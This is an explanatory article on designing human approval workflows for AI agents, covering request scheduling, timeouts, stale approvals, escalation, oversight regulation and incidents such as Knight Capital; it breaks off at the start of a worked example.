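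J. Michael Moore's 1968 paper on late jobs includes a method by T. J. Hodgson for choosing which jobs to drop. As *Moore's Greedy Algorithm for Minimizing the Number of Late Jobs* (Menezes and Plaxton, 2026) describes it, the method adds jobs to the schedule in order of due date. Whenever the newest job would finish late, the method removes the longest job in the schedule, which may be the newest one. This leaves as many jobs as anyone could finish on time.

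For example, suppose a reviewer has these four requests:

| Request | Review time | Expires after | What happens when the software adds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | Total 5 minutes; keep |
| Contract | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | Total 25 minutes; keep for now |
| Refund | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Total 35 minutes, too long; drop the contract, leaving 15 |
| Booking | 10 minutes | 35 minutes | Total 25 minutes; keep |

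The reviewer finishes three requests in time. Working in order of expiry would have saved only the discount and the contract. However, the method treats every request as equally important. If the contract is worth 50,000 dollars and the others 20 dollars each, dropping it to finish the other three would be absurd.

When all reviews take the same time, the losses are easy to include. The scheduler goes through the requests from the largest loss to the smallest and accepts each one if the reviewer can still finish every accepted request before it expires. The reviewer then handles the accepted requests in order of expiry. This works because, as Menezes and Plaxton explain, sets of equally long jobs that can all meet their deadlines form a matroid, a structure in which repeatedly taking the most valuable item that still fits gives the highest total value.

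Suppose four requests each take 10 minutes to review. They expire after 15, 40, 20 and 10 minutes, and missing them would lose 100, 60, 30 and 5 dollars respectively. The reviewer can finish the first three in time by taking them in order of expiry, at 10, 20 and 30 minutes. The 5-dollar request would have to go first, which would make the 100-dollar one late, so the reviewer lets the 5-dollar request lapse. A reviewer who always took the request with the earliest expiry, skipping any that could no longer be finished in time, would spend the first 10 minutes saving 5 dollars and lose the 100.

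This shortcut can fail when reviews differ in length. With 30 minutes left, it would choose a 30-minute review worth 100 dollars over three 10-minute reviews worth 50 dollars each. Ranking by dollars per minute gets this case right, but in other cases it would put a 2-minute review worth 20 dollars ahead of a 30-minute review worth 240, although there is time for only one of them. Even when all requests expire at the same moment, choosing among them is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a limited space, which Lenstra and Shmoys discuss as a standard example of a hard problem. The difficulty is mostly theoretical for a single reviewer, because twelve requests have only 4,096 possible selections and a computer can check each of them with Jackson's rule almost instantly.

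When the reviewer can finish every request in time, the software needs only the expiry times to order them. When some requests have to lapse, it also needs estimates of how long each review will take and how much could be lost if the request lapses. A bad estimate of either could make it drop the wrong request.

Requests that lose money for every minute they wait don't fit into a list of expiry times. The advertising campaign that overspends by 50 dollars a minute never expires, so Jackson's rule would leave it until last. Smith's rule would put it near the top, but doesn't factor in that another request, such as an offer, may expire in three minutes. If each takes two minutes to review and the offer is worth 400 dollars, the manager should take the offer first, because the campaign wastes only another 100 dollars in the meantime. If the offer is worth 40 dollars, the manager should stop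 the campaign first and let the offer lapse. Five requests can be reviewed in only 120 possible orders, so software can add up the losses for each order and choose the one that loses the least.

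## Requests that wait, lapse or are approved too late

Putting requests in the best order only helps if somebody is there to answer them. A manager on a long flight may not see a request until the next day. Software therefore saves the agent's work and starts it again when the answer arrives, usually in four steps:

1. It saves the agent's state, including what the agent has done so far and the action it proposes.
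2. It records a request with an identifier that points to the saved state.
3. It notifies the reviewer.
4. When the reviewer answers, it loads the saved state and passes on the answer.

### How long a paused request can wait

LangGraph, LangChain's software for building agents, lets a developer place a command called an interrupt where the agent should stop. According to the documentation, LangGraph then saves the agent's state, in a database if the developer has set one up, and "waits indefinitely." A developer who wants requests to lapse has to add a timer.

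When the reviewer answers, the agent restarts the current step from the beginning, not from where it stopped. If the step reserves goods and then asks for approval, the agent will reserve them a second time. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or make them safe to repeat. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that resumes at the point of the pause with the saved details unchanged, and lets the agent do other work in the meantime. Keeping the details unchanged stops the agent from ordering 300 monitors after a manager has approved 30, but it doesn't help if the price of the 30 has gone up.

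CIBA, a standard for approval on a separate device, sets a time limit. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a customer who uses a phone to authorize a payment at a shop's terminal. The shop's software sends a request to an identity provider, a service that can confirm who the customer is. The provider returns an identifier and the number of seconds until it expires, then asks the customer for approval on the phone. If the customer approves in time, the shop can exchange the identifier for an access token, a credential that lets it go ahead.

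| | LangGraph interrupt | CIBA request |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | None | Required; 120 seconds in the standard's example |
| Approval three days later | The work restarts | An error, unless the limit was longer than three days |
| Protection against acting twice | Left to the developer | The identifier works only once |

The shop can ask for a longer or shorter limit, but the provider decides. Two minutes suits a customer at a till but would be far too short for a contract.

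### When the opportunity ends and when the facts change

A paused request needs two time limits, one for when the opportunity expires and one for how long the reviewer can rely on the facts behind the approval. A supplier may guarantee a price until Friday while its stock changes every hour, so an approval given on Monday would meet the deadline but could soon rest on outdated stock figures.

The facts behind a request start to age when the agent gathers them, not when the reviewer approves the request. If an agent checks the stock at 9:00, a manager approves the order at 13:10 and the agent places it at 13:15, the approval is five minutes old but the stock figure is more than four hours old.

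Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often approvals become invalid in five simulated computer systems, including a sensor network and a service that distributes computing jobs. A program approved an action if the system met a condition, such as losing no more than 10 percent of its data packets. The researchers then checked the same action against the system's state eight steps later. Between 3.4 and 24.7 percent of the initially correct approvals were no longer valid, depending on the system.

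No people took part, and a step lasts a different length of time in each simulator, so these rates don't apply to managers and purchases. They do show that age alone is a poor guide to whether a verdict still holds. In two systems, the program's verdict changed in almost half of cases after one step, and waiting longer made little difference. In a third, the share of changed verdicts nearly doubled, from 16.5 percent after one step to 32.7 percent after eight.

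The researchers therefore estimate how long each approval will last from how close the facts are to the limit and how quickly they have been changing. Leaving out some technical bounds, the estimate is

$$\text{time an approval lasts} \approx \frac{\text{distance from the limit}}{\text{average recent change per hour}}$$

Suppose a manager can approve purchases of up to 6,000 dollars, and the price of an order has been moving by about 75 dollars an hour. An approval at 5,700 dollars should last 300 ÷ 75 = 4 hours, and one at 5,985 dollars only 12 minutes. In the simulators, rejecting approvals older than their estimated lifetime reduced the share of stale approvals to between 0 and 1.8 percent. The estimate relies on recent price changes, so a sudden jump would still make it wrong.

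Rejecting more approvals also prevents some useful actions. The researchers measured this effect in only one system, the sensor network, where their method scored −960, the same as having no check. A fixed age limit did worse, at −1,200. The test put the fixed limit at a disadvantage because every approval was eight steps old, so a single limit could only reject all of them or none. A fixed limit could do better where waiting times vary.

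### Four defaults on silence

If no one answers a request before its time limit, the system can refuse the action, proceed with it, fall back to a safe state or escalate the request.

| Default | Where it suits | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A wrong action does serious or permanent harm, and not acting costs little | Deleting customer records | It also blocks actions that would prevent harm |
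| Proceed | Mistakes are small and easy to undo | Renaming a shared folder | An absent reviewer approves everything |
| Fall back to a safe state | Both acting and doing nothing could be costly | Freezing a bank card that may be stolen | The safe state has costs of its own |
| Escalate | The stakes are high and there is still time to ask someone else | Renewing a large contract | The second reviewer may not answer either |

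Escalation only postpones the choice, so it always needs one of the other three as a fallback. Whether a state is safe also depends on the circumstances, as with the robotaxis that stopped in intersections.

HiveMQ makes a platform that connects factory equipment to software agents. According to its documentation, *Set Human Oversight*, a team can choose whether an agent goes ahead with an action, skips it for now or cancels it when nobody replies to a request. By default, the agent waits five minutes and then acts as if someone had approved, so a serious action could go through because a team forgot to change the setting. HiveMQ recommends cancelling high-impact actions, such as deleting records or stopping a production line, when nobody replies.

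That advice is doubtful when the request is to stop a production line. In HiveMQ's own example, an agent finds that products have failed a quality check and requests an emergency stop. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the system cancels the request and the line keeps running. Suppose a stop costs 2,000 dollars and running a faulty line until the next shift costs 9,000. If there is a 30 percent chance that the fault is real, the expected loss from running is 2,700 dollars, so the line should stop. The expected losses are equal when that chance is about 22 percent. Keeping the line running but setting the products aside for inspection might be better still, since that is a safe state that costs less than either option.

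HiveMQ also warns that requests can expire overnight before anyone sees them. It suggests notifying someone on call, running the agent only during staffed hours, or letting it proceed after a short wait if that is acceptable for the action. For actions that require a recorded human decision, it recommends cancelling if nobody answers, because the log will then contain a refusal. The log should also state that nobody answered, so that an auditor doesn't think a person considered the request and refused it.

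### The AWS review tiers

Guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts agents' actions by impact and reversibility before any request arises:

- **Autonomous:** the agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions by itself.
- **Notify:** the agent goes ahead with medium-risk actions and makes sure an operator knows.
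- **Approve:** the agent waits for a person's explicit approval before high-risk or irreversible actions.

Software outside the agent enforces the tiers. Automated checks first remove outputs that break the company's policies, so people mainly see the ambiguous cases. Each approval request should include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's past actions.

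AWS lists approval without a timeout as a common mistake, because an agent can stall indefinitely when its reviewer is away. After a timeout, AWS recommends sending the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. It does not list proceeding without a reply as an option, which makes sense for a tier that contains only high-risk or irreversible actions.

In the notify tier, the agent acts at once instead of waiting for an objection, as it would when proceeding on silence. This works only if the operator reads the notice while the action can still be undone. A weekly summary is soon enough for files in a bin that empties after 30 days, but an hour could be too long for a price change on a busy website.

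AWS doesn't say how long a timeout should be, or which of two requests in the approve tier a reviewer should take first.

### When to escalate

A system that waits until expiry before it escalates will reach the backup reviewer too late. The backup needs time to respond, and the agent then needs time to act:

$$\text{latest time to escalate} = \text{expiry} - \text{time to carry out the action} - \text{backup's usual response time}$$

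If an offer expires at 12:00, the agent needs 10 minutes to place the order, and the backup reviewer usually takes 40 minutes to notice a request and decide, the system must escalate by 11:10. If the agent sent the request at 9:00, the first reviewer has had more than two hours to answer by then. If the agent sends it at 11:30, the escalation deadline has passed, so the system should notify both reviewers immediately. An approval after 11:50 comes too late for the agent to place the order, so the default should take effect at 11:50 rather than at noon.

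When to escalate depends on how the backup's "usual" response time is defined. If the backup answers within 40 minutes only half the time, escalating at 11:10 will fail about half the time. If the backup answers within 70 minutes nine times out of ten, the system should escalate by 10:40 for a 90 percent chance of success. Escalating earlier also interrupts the backup with more requests that the first reviewer would have answered anyway, which is worth it for a large contract but not for a small discount. If the system tries two backups in turn and each takes 40 minutes, it must contact the first by 10:30.

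The approval system in T-Systems' *Approvals & HITL* (human in the loop) shows a countdown for each request, which turns red when less than 30 minutes remain. In the example above, it would turn red at 11:30, 20 minutes after the latest time to escalate. The system also notifies backup reviewers as the deadline approaches. If the deadline passes, it can reject the request or send it to a higher tier of reviewers. Sending it higher makes sense if the deadline is an internal target well before the real expiry. If a team enters 12:00 as the deadline for an offer that ends at 12:00, the senior reviewers will get the request after the offer has expired.

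When a request is escalated to a second reviewer, the original reviewer should still be able to answer it. Whichever answer comes first should close the request for both, or one person could refuse a purchase that the other then approves.

### A purchase approved seventy minutes late

Suppose a purchasing agent gets a quote at 9:00, valid until 12:00, for 30 monitors at 190 dollars each. It pauses and asks for approval from the manager, who can approve up to 6,000 dollars. The system never escalates the request. The manager comes out of a meeting and approves it at 13:10.

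| Fact | At 9:00 | At 13:10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 190 dollars each, 5,700 in total | 210 dollars each, 6,300 in total | The order costs 600 dollars more than the manager saw |
| Stock | 45 monitors | 20 monitors | The supplier can't fill the order |
| Authority | The total is within the manager's limit | The total is above the limit | Someone more senior must approve |

A system without a time limit would restart the agent and try to place the order. The supplier might reject it, or accept it at the new price and deliver 20 monitors. The authority check is the easiest to forget because the manager's limit hasn't changed, even though the higher price has taken the order over that limit.

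The system should have closed the request at 11:50 and told the manager that it had lapsed. The 13:10 approval should then not have triggered any action. If the company still wants monitors, the agent can get a new quote and send a new request to someone who can approve 6,300 dollars. LangChain advises developers to recheck the price, inventory and policy after a long pause. It also says that when a separate system handles approvals, a changed request needs a new job rather than an edit to the approved one.

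If the price and stock are unchanged, the manager can approve a new request with one more click. Managers can avoid some repeat requests by approving a range, such as "30 monitors from this supplier, for up to 5,900 dollars, before five o'clock today." The agent could then accept a rise to 5,850 dollars without asking again, but not a rise to 6,300.

Even after a fresh check, the price can change before the agent places the order, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In one countermeasure from *Mind the Gap* (2025), a language model rewrites the user's instructions so that the agent either acts in a single step or confirms the facts immediately before acting. This still depends on the agent following the instructions. A safer method is to put the maximum price and the quantity in the order itself, so that the supplier's software rejects the order if the supplier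 can't meet them.

The approval must also belong to this exact order. In *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), the software computes an identifier, called a hash, from the decision and the choices offered. If the choices change, so does the hash, and the software rejects an answer to the old version. But the hash doesn't cover the facts shown with the question, so if the price rose and the buttons still read "approve" and "refuse," the old answer would still match. The hash for a purchase request should therefore include the supplier, item, quantity, price and delivery address.

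CIBA can give people a simpler link by showing the same short code on the shop's terminal and the customer's phone, so the customer can see that both screens concern the same transaction. Its single-use identifiers also suggest that each approval should cover only one order. If the supplier's confirmation gets lost and the agent tries again, it should not be able to buy the monitors twice.

### Which changes should cancel an approval

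*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software record the facts, policies and authority that each approval relied on, and cancel the approval only if one of these changes. If every new entry in the company's records cancelled an approval, the manager would have to approve the monitors again whenever someone updated the supplier's phone number. A cancelled approval stays cancelled even if the old value returns. In the paper's main example, an agent approves an insurance claim for 4,800 dollars under a rule that requires senior review for claims of 5,000 dollars or more. A new estimate then raises the loss to 7,200 dollars, so the software holds the payment and sends the claim to a senior reviewer.

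The researchers tested this on 42 cases they had written themselves, in which 15 approvals later became invalid. The software detected all 15 and stopped 14 of the actions in time. The other action had already started, so the company would have had to compensate for it. A comparison system, which the researchers had deliberately built never to recheck approvals, caught none. The test therefore shows that the software follows its rules, but not that it would beat a system that simply checks the amount before paying. Two of the four researchers have email addresses at a company called RunCtrl, so they may have a commercial interest in the method.

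The additional checks created more work for reviewers. The software sent them 14 of 43 proposed actions, compared with 5 in the system without later checks. It also held one payment unnecessarily when the amount changed but stayed within the same limit.

In five extra cases with many irrelevant updates, a version that treated every change as important repeated its decision 74 times and cancelled five good approvals. A version that checked only the facts listed as relevant did neither. But this depends on someone listing the right facts. If the list for a purchase leaves out the delivery address, the approval will stand even if someone redirects the monitors to another building.

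### Queues that nobody watches

A request can also wait because nobody knows it exists. In October 2020, a medical center run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began using new patient-records software. When the software couldn't deliver a doctor's order to the right department, it put the order in a separate queue that staff didn't know about. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (VA Office of Inspector General, 2022) reports that more than 11,000 orders had gone undelivered by June 2021. The orders looked delivered to the doctors who had signed them.

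VA reviewers found 149 cases of harm, two of them major. In one, the software failed to deliver an order for psychiatric follow-up for a patient at risk of suicide. Nobody scheduled the appointment, and the patient later called a crisis line and had to go to hospital. The VA's deputy secretary objected that about 77 percent of the orders were for radiology and were not really unfulfilled. The inspectors replied that staff still had to deal with each one. The dispute affects estimates of the backlog's size more than the seriousness of the harm.

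Finding the queue did not solve the problem. Staff reported lost orders four days after the software went live, but they couldn't produce their own list of the queue's contents until March 2022. In June 2022, the official in charge of the new system said the queue held 28 orders on average, but inspectors had found 522 that morning. One morning's count can differ from the average, but 522 is hard to reconcile with the official's claim that the work on the queue was complete.

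A British case is closer to an approval queue. Newcastle Hospitals found letters to family doctors that may never have been sent, according to Digital Health's *Newcastle Hospitals reviewing documents for unsent patient letters* (2023). The Independent's *Hospital trust blames IT error for losing 24,000 doctors’ letters* explains that some letters needed a second clinician's sign-off and stayed in a consultant's document folder if this wasn't done correctly. The hospitals told Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, that the 24,000 documents under review included internal ones, so the headline overstates the number of letters.

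In both hospitals, when nobody responded, nothing happened and the sender didn't find out. A review system should confirm that an agent's request has reached a queue somebody is responsible for, and warn the sender if it hasn't. AWS recommends monitoring how many requests are waiting, but the number alone can mislead. *The Approval Queue Nobody Drains*, a blog post on tianpan.co, contrasts a neglected queue of two requests that have each waited eight hours with a queue of forty that arrived in the last ten minutes.

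A request's age can also be a poor guide to its urgency, since a request from yesterday may have a month left while one from this morning has 20 minutes. An alarm based on the latest time to escalate would flag this morning's request without raising a false alarm about yesterday's.

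## Reaching someone who can change the outcome

A warning can go unread even when it reaches the right inboxes. At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, 2012, an internal system at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, began sending automated e-mails to a group of employees. The e-mails mentioned SMARS, the software that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges, and identified an error as "Power Peg disabled." The system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

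Power Peg was a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, they started Power Peg, which no longer counted the shares it had already traded and so kept sending orders.

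SMARS made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight acquired unwanted positions worth billions of dollars and lost over $460 million on them, or about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading.

### What the e-mails could have prevented

The SEC (2013) found that the faulty installation had caused the e-mails and that they gave Knight a chance to fix the problem before the market opened. It concluded that a procedure for including such messages in Knight's system monitoring "could have prevented" the events, but not that it would have. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the SEC's first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets.

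To prevent the loss, someone would have had to open an e-mail, realize that an error about an abandoned function mattered, find the server with the old software, and update or disconnect it by 9:30. Staff had 89 minutes, which seems long enough to compare the software on eight servers. Recognizing the danger would have been harder. "Power Peg disabled" might have reassured an employee who knew that Knight had retired the function. The e-mails also concerned separate orders for trading before the market opened. Sending the same words to a pager might therefore have achieved little without an explanation of what could happen at 9:30.

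Once trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but its software kept sending orders after the position passed it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, and its figures became inaccurate in heavy trading. The account also held positions from several sources, so the employees couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

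Meanwhile, the technology staff tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which allowed incoming orders to start Power Peg on those servers too.

Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders without anyone having to find the cause. Doing so after 10 minutes would have avoided about $360 million of the loss if it had built up evenly, but it probably did not, and Knight would still have had to unwind the trades it had already made. The SEC criticized Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

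### Four tests for a reviewer

At Knight, the people who saw the position growing could not identify its source, and the people working on the software had no rule for when to disconnect it. Before sending a request to someone, a system should therefore check four things:

1. The reviewer knows enough to judge the request, or can learn enough from the screen.
2. The reviewer has the authority to decide it.
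3. The reviewer can answer before the request expires, with enough time left for the system to act on the answer.
4. The reviewer has a working means of stopping or changing the action.

The fourth test, whether the person has the means to act, is easy to overlook. A person with authority does not always have a login, a button or the phone number of someone who has one. The means must also work while the system is misbehaving. If a "stop" message joins the same queue as 4,000 outgoing e-mails, it may not arrive until they have all been sent.

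Suppose an agent will send a new price list to 4,000 customers at 3:00. At 2:40, a check finds that the prices may omit sales tax. Three people could receive the request:

| Person | Knows the right prices | May decide what to send | Free before 3:00 | Can stop the mailing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales director | Yes | Yes | No, on a flight until 4:00 | Yes |
| Pricing analyst | Yes | No | Yes | No |
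| Technician on duty | No | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the three people passes all four tests, but together they can settle the request. The technician pauses the mailing, the analyst checks the tax, and the director decides at 4:00. This delays the mailing by an hour, which matters little for a price list. It works only if the technician is already allowed to pause a mailing without understanding the prices.

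A reviewer who passes the tests can still give a wrong answer. In Austin, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. The tests only exclude people whose answer could not help. A qualified reviewer can also become useless by approving requests out of habit, so the request must arrive before it expires and the reviewer must have time to examine it.

### What European data protection law requires

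Most requests from agents raise no special legal question. For example, no statute gives people a right to have a human choose the time zone of a sales report. Legal requirements are more likely when software decides something important about a person, such as whether to give them a loan or cancel their contract.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. European data protection authorities interpret it as a general ban on such decisions, with exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. One of their examples of a significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

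Under the authorities' guidelines on Article 22, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's scores without influencing the outcome, the decision is still solely automated and the ban still applies.

A human can review a decision before or after it is made. If the earlier review is meaningful, the ban does not apply. If an exception allows the company to decide automatically, people generally still have a right to human intervention afterward, when they can give their side and contest the result. That reviewer must assess the case thoroughly, including anything new the person has supplied. The two reviewers therefore need different information. For example, someone reconsidering a refused loan should see the applicant's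 explanation, which did not exist when the software produced its score.

Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted in 2021 that the decisions were not fully automated. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that Article 22 applied because the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

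The ruling means that a company must be able to show what its reviewers contributed. It does not set a minimum time per case or a share of decisions that reviewers should reverse, but such numbers can still help identify a problem. An employee who has to clear 200 fraud flags in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each. That might be enough to spot a duplicate account, but it is hardly enough to examine a driver's trips and hear an explanation, so even an employee with full authority to reject a flag may have no realistic opportunity to do so.

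DLA Piper, a law firm, recommends recording reviewers' overrides and analyzing the patterns. A lack of overrides, like a high approval rate for permission prompts, doesn't prove that reviewers are checking carefully, so a company should also include some cases it knows to be wrong and count how many its reviewers catch. It would have to prevent these test cases from affecting real people.

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

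The EU's AI Act goes further on the means people must have to intervene. Its human oversight requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many used for recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. They could therefore cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but normally not one that renames shared folders.

Providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what software recommends. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the system must halt "in a safe state,"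 so a robotaxi's stop button would not be allowed to leave the car in the path of a fire engine.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, the organizations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious enough risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. A company that relies on one director to switch a system off may struggle to meet this duty when that director is unavailable. The article leaves deployers free to organize their own staff, so they need not reserve oversight for the most senior person.

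The dates have changed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the requirements in Articles 14 and 26:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Recruitment, creditworthiness, education | December 2, 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, under the laws listed in Annex I | Medical devices, toys, lifts | August 2, 2028 |

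The new dates apply to both providers and deployers, and regulators can enforce the requirements from then on, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterward, although public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by August 2, 2030. The amended law, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, still lists the same four qualities for a suitable overseer.

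Companies often point to an organizational chart as proof that they have assigned someone to oversee a system, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A chart can show who has authority over whom, but not whether the person named understands the system, is on duty when a request arrives, or can operate the stop button.

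### Meaningful involvement in UK law

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since relaxed the rule on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a change from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The new rules apply from February 5, 2026, and are not retroactive.

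The safeguards are in the part of the Act called *Data protection and privacy*. An organization must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment on the decisions, contest them and obtain human intervention. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, published draft guidance on automated decisions on March 31, 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

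The Act also revised the parallel rules for law enforcement. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, requires anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved in reconsidering a decision to take into account how far profiling (the automated assessment of someone's characteristics) produced the new conclusion. Even a senior officer adds little by running the same software again and reporting the same score.

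When more decisions can be automated, more of the human work comes after the decision, so delays matter more. If an employer's software wrongly rejects an applicant, a reviewer can correct the mistake while the job is open, but once someone else has the job, the reviewer can probably correct only the record. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, calls for human review to be timely as well as meaningful and competent. The European guidelines and Article 26 are specific about reviewers' competence and authority but set no general time limit for their answers, so an organization has to work out a limit based on when each decision takes effect.

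### The most senior person or the nearest one

Sending every request to the most senior person soon creates a bottleneck, even though it looks like the safest way to pass the authority test. A director who has time for 12 requests a day but receives 40 will have a backlog of 140 by the end of a five-day week. The director could answer faster by reading less, but then the most qualified person would be reviewing the requests in name only.

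The nearest colleague can answer sooner than the director but may know less or lack the authority to decide. If the colleague has to forward every request to the director, the extra step only adds delay. Giving the colleague authority over some requests solves this, but the company then has to decide which ones.

One way to set the limit is to compare the cost of waiting with the cost of extra mistakes. Let $c$ be the loss for each minute of waiting, $t_s$ and $t_n$ the minutes that the senior and the nearest person take to answer, and $e_s$ and $e_n$ their chances of deciding wrongly. If a wrong decision costs $L$, the nearest person should decide when

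$$L < \frac{c\,(t_s - t_n)}{e_n - e_s}$$

Suppose the director answers in 45 minutes and is wrong 2 percent of the time, while the colleague answers in 2 minutes and is wrong 10 percent of the time. If waiting costs 10 dollars a minute, asking the director adds 430 dollars in delay. Dividing this by the difference in error rates, 0.08, shows that the director is the better choice only when a wrong decision would cost more than 5,375 dollars. If it would cost 2,000 dollars, the expected total loss is 220 dollars with the colleague and 490 with the director. If it would cost 20,000 dollars, the expected loss is 2,020 dollars with the colleague and 850 with the director.

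The limit rises to 26,875 dollars if waiting costs 50 dollars a minute and falls to zero if waiting costs nothing. At zero, the director should decide everything, but only because the formula leaves out the director's own time. If the director's review takes up 20 dollars' worth more time than the colleague's, requests with less than 250 dollars at stake should still go to the colleague. A single spending limit for all requests will therefore be too low for urgent ones and too high for those that can wait.

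Few companies know how often their reviewers are wrong, so the calculated limit is only a starting point. The colleague's error rate may also be higher for large, unusual requests than for small ones, which is a reason to set the actual limit lower.

### Delegating limited authority in advance

A company can write down these limits before any request arrives, so that nobody has to work out who is in charge during an emergency. The power to pause an agent is the most useful one to share widely. Suppose an agent may be paying refunds twice, which would lose 300 dollars a minute, and pausing it costs 20 dollars a minute in delayed refunds and complaints. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 20 ÷ 300, or about 7 percent. A clerk who sees two identical payments knows enough to pause the agent, but restarting it requires someone who can tell whether the fault is gone.

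A company with purchasing agents might delegate authority as follows:

| Power | Who holds it | Limit | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause an agent | Anyone in purchasing | One hour, unless the purchasing lead extends it | None needed |
| Approve an order | Purchasing lead | 6,000 dollars per order and 15,000 per day | Senior buyer |
| Restart a paused agent | Purchasing lead | Only after finding the cause | Senior buyer |
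| Accept a supplier's new bank account | Finance director | Only after phoning the supplier on a known number | Financial controller |

When the hour runs out, the agent should stay paused and the system should send the question to the lead or the deputy. If the agent restarted by itself, the fault would resume before anyone had examined it.

The daily limit stops individually acceptable orders from adding up to an unacceptable total. Without it, an agent could get three $5,900 orders approved and spend $17,700. Knight's losses grew in a similar way, from millions of orders that each looked small, and the SEC's rule required limits on the firm's total exposure. Software should enforce the limits and show them to the reviewer. In one part of Knight's business, trading already shut down automatically when certain strategies exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but the firm had not connected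 SMARS to anything similar.

Software outside the agent should also choose the reviewer. If an agent can send the same order to either the lead or the senior buyer, it may end up with the more lenient one, or ask the second after the first has refused.

The AI Act lets police act first under limited authority when they use remote biometric identification to search recordings for a particular suspect. They must generally request authorization from a judge or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the linked personal data. This lets an investigation start at night without a judge, but the 48-hour limit applies only to the request, not to the decision. Officers will also still know what they saw after the data is deleted, so the arrangement suits searches better than actions that do permanent harm.

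### Choosing deputies who can act

Each deputy should be a named person, because "the finance team" can receive a request without anyone on it feeling responsible. The deputy must pass the same four tests as the person they replace, and the system must contact them early enough for an answer to help. A deputy who has never seen the supplier records fails the first test, and one who has formal authority but no login fails the fourth.

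Deputies are most useful when they are free at different times from the people they replace. Suppose a purchasing lead and her deputy, the senior buyer, can each respond in time to 80 percent of requests. If their absences are unrelated, the chance that neither can respond is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If the buyer is unavailable for half of the lead's absences, perhaps because they attend the same meetings, the chance rises to 10 percent. A deputy in another office or on another shift may help more than a better-qualified one at the next desk.

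A company can check these arrangements by sending a harmless test request at an unannounced time, such as Saturday morning, and measuring the time until the test action stops. If the deputy replies in 3 minutes but needs another 40 to find someone with the password, the company should plan on 43 minutes. It should repeat the drill when people change jobs, since the list may still name a deputy who has left.

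## One afternoon's requests, sorted step by step

Once a company has named its reviewers and their deputies, it can sort requests in seven steps:

1. Settle whatever a rule, a record or an automated check can settle.
2. For each remaining request, name someone who can change the outcome.
3. Subtract the time for the reviewer to respond, the review and the agent's action from the time left.
4. Estimate the loss if nobody answers and the default on silence takes effect.
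5. Group requests that share a question.
6. Choose synchronous review, a batch or a queue, or skip the review if it costs more than it is likely to save.
7. Set the fallback for requests that nobody answers in time.

This example uses an invented British company that sells furniture online. At 1:00 p.m., its agents have eight requests waiting for three people. The finance manager is in a meeting until 2:00. The operations manager usually responds within 15 minutes and the engineer within 5.

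| Request | What the agent asks |
|---|---|
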